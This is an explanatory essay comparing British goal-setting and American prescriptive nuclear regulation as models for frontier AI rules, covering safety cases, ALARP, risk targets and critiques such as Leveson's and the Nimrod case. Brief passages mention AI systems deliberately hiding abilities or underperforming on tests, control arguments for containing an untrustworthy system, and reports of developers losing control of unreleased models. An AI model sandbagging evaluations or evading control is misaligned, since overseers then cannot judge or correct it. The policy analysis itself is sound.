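# British goal-setting and American prescriptive nuclear regulation as models for AI rules

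## How British and American nuclear regulation work

Goal-setting regulation states the result a company must achieve and leaves the method to the company. Prescriptive regulation states the specific actions, designs or limits a company must comply with. Writers on AI policy often call the two principle-based and rule-based. Anyone drafting a law for frontier AI (general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence) must choose one or combine them. The law could require a developer to keep the risk of a catastrophe very low and show how it has done so. Or it could list the tests the developer must run, the security it must install and the test results that rule out a release.

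Nuclear power has a long record of regulation under both approaches. British law mostly sets goals and requires reactor operators to argue that they have met them. They do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. American law has mostly specified in detail what operators must build and do. Regulators in both countries face two problems that AI regulators also face. Severe accidents are too rare for anyone to estimate the risk by counting them, and companies know far more about their own systems than inspectors do. Some AI researchers now want developers to write safety cases too, so the comparison with nuclear regulation comes up often.

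### The British regime

Before 1974, British factories, mines and shops each had their own safety Acts, with hundreds of sets of detailed regulations under them, and a new machine or process could easily be covered by none of them. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens, a former chairman of the National Coal Board, concluded that there was too much law, and worried that it led managers and workers to treat safety as the inspector's responsibility. Parliament responded with the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which put general duties on employers in every industry. An employer must ensure the safety of its employees and avoid exposing other people to risk, "so far as is reasonably practicable".

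The courts had already defined "reasonably practicable" in Edwards v National Coal Board (1949). A miner had died when the unsupported side of an underground road fell on him, and the Coal Board argued that it was not reasonably practicable to shore the road up. The Court of Appeal rejected the defence. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk must be weighed against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. An employer may stop reducing a risk only if it can show that the money, time or trouble required would be in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Engineers and regulators call this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

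Under the ALARP test, an employer can leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly more than its benefit. Suppose an extra pump would cost £3 million and prevent harm valued at £2 million. The pump would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would probably still require it, because £3 million is not grossly more than £2 million. Neither Parliament nor the court in Edwards set the ratio at which a cost becomes gross. In a prosecution under the 1974 Act, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

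Nuclear sites are also subject to the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, which forbids anyone to run a reactor without a site licence. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants the licence and has wide discretion over its terms. According to *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), a commentary by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, the Act requires each licence to include the conditions that ONR "considers necessary or desirable in the interests of safety". In practice, every licence has the same 36 conditions.

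A few of the conditions are specific, such as those in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) on marking the site boundary and putting up warning notices. Most require the company to devise and carry out "adequate arrangements" for something, as HSE's *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions* explains, and leave the company to work out what adequate means. Breaching either kind of condition is a criminal offence.

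Licence condition 14 requires arrangements for producing safety cases, and condition 23 requires an adequate case for any operation that may affect safety. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) states that the dutyholder, the company legally responsible for safety, both writes and owns the safety case. On a nuclear site, the dutyholder is the licence holder. The main readers should be the company's own directors, designers and plant staff, with the regulator as a secondary reader.

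A good safety case makes claims and supports them with arguments and evidence. A company might claim that its reactor will always shut down on demand, argue that two independent systems can each do the job, and offer test records for both. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, describes the early version of the case as closer to a statement of intent, with the full evidence due by the time the plant operates. After that, the company must keep the case current and, under condition 15, review it periodically. In practice, the big reviews happen every ten years and compare an old plant with modern standards.

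ONR's inspectors then assess the case, usually by sampling it. They judge it against ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which sets out what the regulator expects on everything from siting to waste. Inspectors first check whether the plant follows good engineering practice, then compare it with numerical targets, which have two levels. ONR expects a plant to meet at least the "basic safety level". Once a plant reaches the much stricter "basic safety objective", inspectors normally stop pressing for more, although the legal duty to do what is reasonably practicable still applies.

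| What the target covers | Basic safety level | Basic safety objective |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly radiation dose to a worker who handles radiation, normal running | 20 millisieverts (also the legal limit) | 1 millisievert |
| Yearly dose to anyone off the site, normal running | 1 millisievert (also the legal limit) | 0.02 millisieverts |
| Death of any one person, on or off the site, from accidents there | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
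| Accidents at one facility that give someone off the site more than 1,000 millisieverts | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| Accidents at the site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

Target 9, in the last row, is the closest to people's worries about AI. It covers immediate and eventual deaths, including from cancers that appear decades later, and counts those within British borders over 100 years. ONR uses the figure as a proxy for the wider damage such an accident would do to a country, including the clean-up. An operator estimates how its plant compares with the target using a probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates how likely each chain of failures is and how much harm it would do. The 2026 draft keeps both Target 9 figures. It also states that the whole numerical framework has no legal status, so missing a target can lead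 to scrutiny and possibly enforcement, but the offence would be failing the ALARP duty or breaching the licence.

ONR can stop work at several points. Nobody can build a reactor without the licence, and the licence conditions set later hold points, such as requiring ONR's consent to restart a reactor after a periodic shutdown. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), the report of a taskforce commissioned by the Prime Minister, lists stronger powers: ONR can order a company to shut down an operation that poses an unacceptable risk, and it can prosecute.

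The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is younger than the system it runs. A nuclear inspectorate began work in 1960, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and became part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general workplace regulator, in the mid-1970s. HSE issued the licences for more than three decades, and older documents carry its name. In 2011 HSE turned its nuclear arm into an agency called the ONR. The Energy Act 2013 made the ONR a separate body, established in 2014 according to the *Office for Nuclear Regulation Post Implementation Review 2022* (2022). The inspectors, the licence conditions and the principles carried over.

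### The American regime

In the United States, by contrast, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allows the regulator to license a plant only if it finds that the plant will give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define adequate protection, and nobody has reduced it to a number. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civil nuclear power, decides what it means. Congress created the NRC in 1974 by splitting up the old Atomic Energy Commission. The NRC defines adequate protection mainly by writing rules, and a plant that complies with them is presumed safe enough.

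The two systems also treat cost differently. In Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC (1987), a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may do so for safety improvements beyond that level. British law sets no such level, and the balancing test from Edwards applies however high or low the risk.

Most of the technical rules for existing reactors are in Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 50). One appendix contains general design criteria for such things as containment, electric power and reactor shutdown, and another covers quality assurance. A separate section makes specified editions of parts of the American engineering code for boilers and pressure vessels federal law, with the NRC's amendments. Each operating licence also includes "technical specifications", which set limits such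 as how long a plant may run with one emergency pump out of service before it has to shut down.

The NRC also issues regulatory guides, which are not binding. Each describes a method the NRC's staff already accept for meeting a rule. A company can propose another method, but many would rather not spend the time and money needed to persuade the staff.

An applicant for an American licence submits a safety analysis report, a long technical document that resembles a British safety case but mainly shows that the design meets the NRC's requirements. NRC staff check it chapter by chapter against a published review plan. An independent committee of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, has traditionally reviewed the application too, but Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that a new rule concentrates its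 work on novel and safety-significant matters. The Atomic Energy Act also requires a hearing before a new reactor can get a construction permit, even if no one objects.

Once a plant is running, the NRC monitors it through resident inspectors who work there full time, normally at least two to a site. It has done this since the late 1970s. The inspectors walk the plant, read the logs and enter the control room unannounced. ONR also assigns inspectors to particular sites, but they visit rather than work there full time.

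However, under the "backfit rule", 10 CFR 50.109, the NRC generally cannot impose a new requirement on an existing plant unless it shows that the change would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost. It does not have to show this for changes needed to ensure adequate protection or to bring a plant back into compliance. The burden of proof may be the deepest difference between the two systems, because in Britain the operator has to justify not making a proposed safety improvement to an old reactor.

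### Cooling the core after a pipe break

A loss-of-coolant accident shows how the two regimes handle the same engineering problem. In a water-cooled reactor, the fuel sits in thin metal tubes, called cladding, and pumps push water past them. If a large pipe breaks, the water escapes. The nuclear chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps producing heat in the fuel, at first several per cent of full power. Unless emergency systems quickly replace the water, the cladding, usually a zirconium alloy, gets hot enough to react with steam. The reaction gives off more heat, produces hydrogen and leaves the cladding brittle. Brittle cladding can shatter when cold water arrives, and the fuel may then collapse into a heap that water cannot flow through.

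The American answer is section 50.46 of Part 50. The Atomic Energy Commission published it in January 1974, after public hearings that had lasted well over a year. The text in force in July 2026, in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, requires every reactor of this kind to have an emergency cooling system and sets five criteria for its calculated performance:

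- The cladding must not get hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).
- Oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point.
- The reaction must not produce more than 1% of the hydrogen that would result if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
- The core must keep a shape that water can still cool.
- The system must hold the temperature down and remove the decay heat for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

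The rule also specifies how the company must do its calculations. They must cover a range of pipe breaks, up to a complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling circuit, with water pouring from both ends. The company can use a realistic computer model if it estimates the uncertainty and shows a "high level of probability" of staying within the limits, or it can build its model from a list of required and acceptable features in an appendix. If it later finds an error that changes the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F, it must report the error within 30 days.

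British operators are not given most of the detailed technical requirements found in American rules. According to the UK government's *10th CNS UK national report*, a filing under the international Convention on Nuclear Safety, eight of Britain's nine operating reactors are advanced gas-cooled reactors. These use carbon dioxide as the coolant and steel for the cladding, so a temperature limit for zirconium in steam would not apply to them. The ninth is water-cooled. The same British principles cover both designs by setting targets for the harm an accident causes and leaving the operator to work out how hot the cladding may get.

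At the water-cooled plant, the operator first estimates how often the pipe might break. If the estimate is once in 20,000 years, Target 4 in ONR's principles sets a basic safety level of 100 millisieverts for the dose to anyone off the site and 500 for anyone on it. For a leak likely to happen more than once in 1,000 years, the off-site level is 1 millisievert. The off-site objective is 0.01 millisieverts, however rare the fault. ONR expects pessimistic assumptions in the calculation: the person stands at the worst spot, the weather is bad, and no one evacuates unless the operator can show that evacuation is highly likely.

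To work back from a dose to a design, the operator has to choose its own limit for the cladding and justify it with experiments on that kind of fuel. It can borrow the American figure of 2,200°F, but would still have to argue that this suits its fuel and its reactor. Fingleton points out that a goal-setting regime should allow companies to rely on accepted foreign standards, but complains that they get little benefit from this in Britain. Next, the operator works through the sequences in which the emergency pumps also fail, and compares the total risk with the targets for deaths. It then has to ask whether another pump or a bigger water tank would make the plant safer and, if so, whether the cost is grossly out of proportion to the safety gained. This ALARP test has no counterpart in section 50.46. If ONR's inspectors are not convinced, they can withhold permission.

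*Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis* (2026), a technical history of the American rule, finds that its drafters meant the temperature and oxidation limits as surrogates for keeping the core in a coolable shape. In *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), the NRC proposed replacing the criteria because research had found ways for cladding to become brittle that the old limits did not capture. McCree (2016) sent the commissioners a final draft for approval in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling System Requirements and Related Fuel Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, but the rule still contained the 1974 limits in 2026.

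### A difference of degree

Section 50.46 is about as prescriptive as nuclear law gets, yet two of its five criteria are goals with no number attached, and it does not specify how many pumps a company must install. The British regime is similarly mixed. Its licence conditions are binding law, and Condition 23 requires the operator to derive operating limits from its safety case and stay within them, so a British control room works to fixed limits much as an American one does. The operator commits an offence if it breaks these limits, even though it wrote them.

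The 2014 principles run to 225 pages, and many technical guides supplement them. Formally, all of this guidance is advice to inspectors, but companies understandably read it as a list of what they need to do to win approval, since inspectors assess their work against it. EDF Energy's safety report for the UK EPR, the reactor design now under construction at Hinkley Point C, includes a chapter on ALARP. In that chapter, *Review of PSA Results* compares the calculated risks with the basic safety objectives as part of the argument. Fingleton concluded that the guidance "has become prescriptive", and that companies rarely challenge the regulator because they fear delay or damage to their reputations. Fingleton was making a case for reform and did not publish the individual submissions behind it, but ONR seems to accept at least some of the point. In ONR (2026), the consultation paper on the new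 draft, the regulator proposes renaming its numerical targets "risk indicators" and stresses that the lower figures are not targets for companies.

The Americans have been moving the other way for half a century. In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants, and after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 it gradually began using the method in ordinary regulation. In 1986 the commission adopted safety goals. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents that Americans face, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Like the British targets, these goals are policy, and a licence does not depend on meeting them. However, they are set relative to other risks, while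 ONR's figures are absolute.

The maintenance rule of 1991, 10 CFR 50.65, went further and brought goal-setting regulation into Part 50. Each operator sets its own performance goals for equipment that matters to safety, such as valves and pumps, in proportion to its importance, rather than following a maintenance schedule prescribed by the NRC. The operator must then monitor the results and take corrective action when the equipment falls short. In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, a licensing route for any type of reactor, which extends the idea to whole designs. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reports that designers who take this route can use risk analyses to determine their safety requirements.

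## The argument for goals and safety cases in AI rules

Researchers who want goal-setting regulation for frontier AI base their argument on how little anyone knows about making these systems safe. A government can write a good detailed rule only if it knows which precautions work. In AI the precautions are new, the systems change within months, and most of the people who understand them work for the developers. A law that prescribed today's methods would probably include some of the wrong ones, and companies that complied would have little reason to look for better ones.

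### Goals first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the choice between a specific rule and a broad duty with a speed limit. A driver can check a limit of 70 miles per hour on the speedometer, and the police can enforce it with a camera. But a driver can keep to the limit and still be going too fast in fog. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed covers the fog, but it leads to arguments about what is reasonable.

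The trade-offs are much the same for AI. Fixed rules give developers certainty and cost less to enforce, but they need frequent updating and encourage companies to tick boxes or look for loopholes. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that cut emissions during official tests. Goals last longer and reward a company for finding a better precaution. But they cost more to enforce, leave room for arbitrary decisions, and can make it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

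Legislators can set goals for some requirements and prescribe details for others. Schuett and colleagues think a law could already list the information that developers must report. For preventing misuse, they would keep even voluntary standards fairly general. In 2024, much of the work on getting models to refuse harmful requests relied on training them with human ratings of their answers. New research suggested that changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally might work better. A rule requiring training with human ratings would have discouraged the newer method. A standard could instead specify how well a model must withstand "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get it to ignore its restrictions.

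They advise starting with goals, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and having regulators and independent experts closely supervise how developers meet them. Governments would also need to build up their regulators urgently. A developer might have to submit a safety case before deploying each new frontier system, and regulators would need powers to investigate and to correct any problems they found. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices, as the NRC's resident inspectors do at American reactors. As good practice emerged, more of the requirements would become rules.

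Schuett and colleagues base this advice on seven assumptions:

- Nobody understands the risks well, and they change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still at an early stage.
- Developers are in the best position to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so someone has to watch them closely.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's precautions more easily than they can write detailed rules.
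- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

If any of these is wrong, they accept that a more prescriptive approach might be better. They also admit that a company with bad incentives, which would interpret a goal in its own favour, might equally game a rule.

The argument rests largely on the assumption that regulators find it easier to judge precautions than to prescribe them. This is often true, because an inspector can find a flaw in a safety argument without being able to design a reactor. But if nobody knows whether a test would detect a dangerous ability in an AI system, an inspector reading the results is no better off than an official trying to write the rule.

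### What an AI safety case contains

The idea of safety cases for frontier AI comes largely from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*. They sorted the arguments a developer could make into four kinds, and compared them with reasons why a robber will not steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The robber is an infant.
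- **Control:** The system might be able to cause one if left unrestricted, but monitoring and other restrictions prevent it. The robber is in jail.
- **Trustworthiness:** The system could cause one but reliably behaves as intended. The robber does not steal.
- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system to be safe. The head of the security service says the diamond is secure.

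They expected developers to move down this list as systems became more capable.

An inability argument begins with a red team, a group that looks for ways to misuse or break the system. The team lists ways the system could cause a catastrophe and designs harmless tasks that test for the same abilities. The developer then trains the system on human demonstrations of those tasks. If the system still fails, the developer argues that it could not cause a catastrophe in any of the listed ways either. However, the red team might have missed a method, or users might later find better ways to draw out the system's abilities. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety, which a developer could show if the system also fails easier versions of the tasks.

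Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, worked out how companies and regulators could use such a document. They divide it into four parts and sketch an example of each:

- **Scope:** This states which system and which use the case covers. In the example, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software that people use with the model. Once the improvement exceeds that allowance, the developer must write a new case.
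- **Objectives:** These define "safe enough". In the example, a risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more.
- **Arguments:** These break the objective into smaller claims. The example uses an inability argument: the model stays below a list of capability limits, and a model below those limits could not cause such an event.
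- **Evidence:** This includes test results, the red team's report and records of how experts chose the capability limits.

A regulator could start by requiring developers to submit safety cases only so that it can learn from them, with no power to block a release. It could later require developers to get its approval before deployment, or use an old safety case to decide whether a developer had been negligent.

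Under this approach, a system counts as unsafe until its developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Buhl and colleagues conclude that if nobody can write an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system, nobody should deploy it. This is probably the best reason to prefer safety cases. A company that follows a fixed list of rules may still release a system with a danger the rule-writers failed to foresee, whereas having to make a safety case requires the company to look for such dangers itself and wait if it cannot rule them out.

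### One duty written three ways

Suppose a government wants to stop AI systems from causing mass deaths. It could write the duty in any of these forms:

- **As a goal:** The developer must keep the yearly chance that its system causes an event killing at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million.
- **As a safety-case requirement:** Before release, the developer must give the regulator a structured argument, with evidence, that the chance is below 1 in 10 million a year for the stated users and safeguards. It may not release the system until the regulator accepts the argument, and it must revise the argument when anything it relies on changes.
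- **As a fixed testing rule:** Before release, the developer must train the system further on a set of expert demonstrations and then give it the regulator's test on biological weapons. It may not release a system that answers more than half of the questions correctly.

The goal on its own is almost impossible to enforce, because a company could break it for decades without anyone dying. The safety-case requirement gives the regulator an argument to inspect. A company that released a system without an accepted safety case would be breaking the law whether or not anyone was hurt.

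The testing rule, whose 50% threshold comes from an example in Clymer and colleagues, is the easiest to apply. But it would block a system with excellent safeguards that scored 51%, and allow one that scored 49% even if it could shut down a hospital's computers.

### Evidence for a limit of 1 in 10 million

The 1 in 10 million limit is strict even by nuclear standards. It matches ONR's basic safety objective for accidents that kill 100 or more people. A plant does not have to meet that objective, but in the AI example any risk at or above the limit is unacceptable.

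No developer could show from experience that the rate of such an event was below 1 in 10 million a year. To be 95% confident of that, it would need about 30 million years of operation without one. Reactor operators cannot wait that long either, but their probabilistic risk assessments can start from measured failure rates for many pumps, valves and other parts.

A developer could try the same with AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten groups a year seriously try to use a system to kill 1,000 people, and that 1 in 100 of them would succeed if the system helped fully. To stay below the limit, the safeguards would have to fail in fewer than 1 in a million attempts. Confirming this by direct testing would take about 3 million realistic attacks without a failure. Even then the result could mislead, because once one attacker finds a jailbreak that works, the others can copy it.

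An inability argument depends on the tests rather than on safeguards. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the testers missed a dangerous ability, and such a miss would carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, the risk from that mistake alone is 1 in 100,000 a year, a hundred times the limit. Clymer and colleagues list several ways testers could make this mistake, including a system deliberately hiding what it can do.

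The choice of limit is also unsettled. Clymer and colleagues give a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the deployment period as an example of an acceptable limit. If that period were a year, their limit would be 10,000 times looser.

Buhl and colleagues offer their figure only as an illustration. They expect early safety cases to use broad objectives stated in words, or substitutes such as capability limits, and later ones to measure risk more directly as methods improve. For now, a calculation like the ones above is mainly useful for finding the weakest part of an argument.

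### Whether the conditions hold in late 2026

Buhl and colleagues name six conditions that favour safety cases over specific rules. In 2024 they thought most of these conditions were likely to hold for frontier AI, though they do not think safety cases are always better.

**Experts are still unsure which precautions work.** In November 2026 Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

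**Rules are hard to change.** How hard depends on the country's lawmaking as well as the technology, but delay matters more when the technology is advancing fast. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, first saw a model break into its small, weakly defended test network in April 2026. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards off, faced no active defenders and got some extra access through a setup error. Even so, a law that had set the April test as its measure of danger would have needed rewriting by December.

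**Developers know much more than regulators.** Governments have narrowed this gap. The AI Security Institute, which *Our Research Agenda* describes as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security, tests models before release. But Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *Catastrophic Liability* that outside regulators may not see systems that companies use only internally.

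**The risk is high.** Buhl and colleagues called high risk only "possible" in 2024, because experts disagreed so much. The evidence is now much stronger for cyberattacks. The institute said its December results supported the "Critical" rating that OpenAI had given both models. Experts still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems.

**There are few developers.** Each safety case needs its own review, so the method suits a small industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models, but Chinese companies release models that are only some months behind. Some of these companies publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which lets anyone modify it. The safety case for such a model would have to cover changes that the developer can't see or reverse.

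**The developers can afford it.** This is the easiest condition to judge. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading.

The conditions favour safety cases at least as strongly as they did in 2024, mainly because the risk is growing. But a regulator may not be able to review the cases well. Buhl and colleagues warn against relying heavily on safety cases until reviewers have enough expertise, because errors and confirmation bias have undermined the method in other industries. They would also keep some specific rules, especially for risks that experts understand better. As frontier AI advances, regulators could turn the best practices from earlier safety cases into rules for systems at the level those cases covered.

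### How these authors use nuclear power

Schuett and colleagues cite American nuclear regulation as an example of regulation that began with detailed rules and later moved towards goals. In their account, the NRC changed course from the 1990s because its rules had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island, yet still seemed too burdensome. They recommend the opposite order for AI and explain the difference in a footnote. The US military first developed nuclear technology, so the early regulators knew more than the industry did, an advantage that AI regulators lack.

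Britain seems closer to what they propose, though Fingleton's complaint about ONR's guidance suggests that the later move towards rules can go too far.

Buhl and colleagues cite both countries as requiring a regulator to approve a safety case before granting a licence. They cite ONR's guide to licensing for Britain and 10 CFR 52.79 for the United States, which lists what an applicant must put in its final safety analysis report. That report is mainly about compliance, so it is a weaker precedent than the British safety case for letting a developer choose its own methods. Buhl and colleagues do not discuss this difference.

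Clymer and colleagues look to Britain for a narrower purpose. They recommend that AI regulators publish guidelines for judging safety cases, like ONR's Safety Assessment Principles, and then turn as much of that guidance as possible into hard standards. Kierans and colleagues draw nuclear lessons from the United States and Japan, and deal mainly with legal liability and how companies govern themselves.

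### Who uses AI safety cases now

Anthropic and Google DeepMind took up the idea early. In 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* noted that Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in its plans for more dangerous models, and that Google DeepMind had made a safety case tested by a red team one of its levels of protection. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that both companies include safety cases in their safety frameworks, their own policies for managing severe risks. Under such a framework, unlike under a British nuclear licence condition, the company itself decides whether the argument is good enough.

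The AI Security Institute uses safety cases as a research tool and says that writing them helps its teams decide which experiments to run. For example, its researchers sketch an argument that a developer's controls would contain a powerful system, look for abilities that would defeat those controls, and build tests for those abilities. Its published sketches include an argument that a system cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks and another that a developer can control an untrustworthy system.

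These sketches are not finished safety cases. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote for the institute that safety cases were probably most useful for decisions inside companies. They added that nobody could yet write a full and correct one for a frontier system. Among other things, researchers did not know how to word the main claim, how to measure their confidence in an argument, or whether future models might deliberately do badly on tests.

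## The argument for specific rules, and doubts about safety cases

If nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier AI system, a regulator that demanded one would have to accept weak arguments or block every release. Specific rules require less, because an inspector can check whether a developer ran a mandatory test or reported an incident on time even when nobody can say how safe the system is.

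### What specific rules make easier

A specific rule makes a breach easy to prove. California's AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, so the state only has to establish two dates. To enforce a duty to keep risk acceptable, the state would have to persuade a court that a careful developer would have done more. British law eases this problem by putting the burden of proof on the employer. A government that copied the British goal without shifting the burden of proof would still have to prove that the developer should have done more.

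Supporters of goal-setting answer that easily checked rules are often easy to evade. A developer that knows the government's test can train its model to do badly on it while keeping the dangerous ability. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a company that reaches the same abilities with less computing is exempt.

Specific rules also let people other than the regulator check compliance. Steinzor (2011), in *Lessons from the North Sea*, objected that the safety cases for British oil platforms were confidential. Only the company, its consultants, the regulator and sometimes a workers' representative could read a whole one, so insurers, investors and campaigners could not judge them. When the law sets a published limit, a whistleblower with one document may be able to show that a company broke it. But safety cases don't have to be secret. EDF Energy published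 its safety report for the UK EPR, and an AI regulator could require companies to publish a version with the dangerous details removed.

Specific rules give companies certainty, but companies may stop thinking once they comply. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, investigated the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. He found that many safety regulations "impose solutions rather than objectives" and had fallen behind the technology, as quoted by the industry blog Bud's Offshore Energy. He also saw a danger that compliance would take precedence over safety. Britain adopted safety cases offshore as a result. But Sujan, Habli and Kelly (2016) warn in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* that writing safety cases can also become a box-ticking exercise.

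How fast rules go out of date depends on what they cover. Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea platforms after Piper Alpha, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation by Nancy Leveson* that rule-writers could never have kept up with offshore technology. He says detailed rules work for American nuclear submarines because one organisation runs a few similar classes of boat, whereas almost every oil platform is different. A handful of companies build broadly similar frontier AI systems, which suits detailed rules, but they replace those systems every few months, which makes the rules hard to keep up to date.

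The best argument for specific rules in AI is probably that regulators are weak. Under a safety-case regime, officials must find the mistakes in an argument written by a company with far more money and knowledge. When Steinzor wrote, the American offshore regulator had about 55 inspectors for 3,500 facilities, and a British safety case for a medium-sized platform was 390 to 610 pages long. With rules, the government needs its best experts mainly to write them. It can borrow experts from universities and question companies at public hearings, as the Atomic Energy Commission did for emergency cooling. Less specialised inspectors can then apply the rules.

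Schuett and colleagues would reply that judging a precaution is still easier than prescribing one. A flawed rule can also last for decades, as the 1974 emergency cooling limits have.

Distrust of AI companies strengthens the political case for specific rules. In September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards. It complained that developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. However, a goal could satisfy this demand as well as a detailed rule could, if the government set the goal and could reject a company's claim to have met it.

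### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the best-known criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that engineers asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is safe and give less weight to everything else, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Engineers asked to find out how the same system could kill someone would look in different places. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) restates this objection and another of hers, that companies use safety cases to justify systems they have already built. By then a serious flaw is expensive to fix, so the people writing the safety case have a strong reason not to find one.

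Confirmation bias could spread to the regulator, who reads a well-organised argument and starts to think like its authors. *Fwd: NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a message from a 2014 debate among safety engineers, records agreement that safety cases increase the need for adversarial review. Its author understood Leveson to believe that strong prescription makes this review easier. In the same debate, Ladkin (2014, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*) asked why, if confirmation bias was such a big problem, the people who certify civil aircraft did not suffer badly from it.

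Wilkinson accepts that the bias is real and says it is why British and Australian offshore regulators challenge safety cases so hard. He faults Leveson for paying too little attention to the regulator. He also points out that prescriptive rules rest on the claim that anyone who follows them will be safe, which is equally hard to prove. Leveson had written that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for the claim and said the published North Sea data did not support it.

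Neither of them could settle the matter with data, because major accidents are rare and many things besides the safety case affect them. Wilkinson's best evidence is a 2003 literature review for HSE, which found good support for the view that safety cases helped offshore companies identify and control hazards. Some of these companies had never examined their operations so systematically. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but they take confirmation bias seriously. Although they work on safety cases, they call the evidence for the method's value poor. They add that the evidence for most safety activities is also poor, so the useful question is whether safety cases work better than the alternatives.

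Leveson's objection applies especially to the inability arguments that AI developers make, because these succeed when testers fail to draw out a dangerous ability. Careless testing of a model therefore gives the developer the evidence it wants, whereas careless testing of a pump may leave a reactor operator with no usable evidence. Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators also review "risk cases", which argue that the system is dangerous. Paying a separate team to write one would give that team a reason to search harder for dangerous abilities.

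### The Nimrod

The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan just after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no fire suppression system, a danger that dated from design decisions made decades earlier.

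The Ministry of Defence commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod, and the manufacturer finished it the year before the crash. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official review, published in 2009. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the review's finding that the safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". Those involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The review also criticised QinetiQ, the firm hired as independent adviser, for supporting the work without reading the manufacturer's reports.

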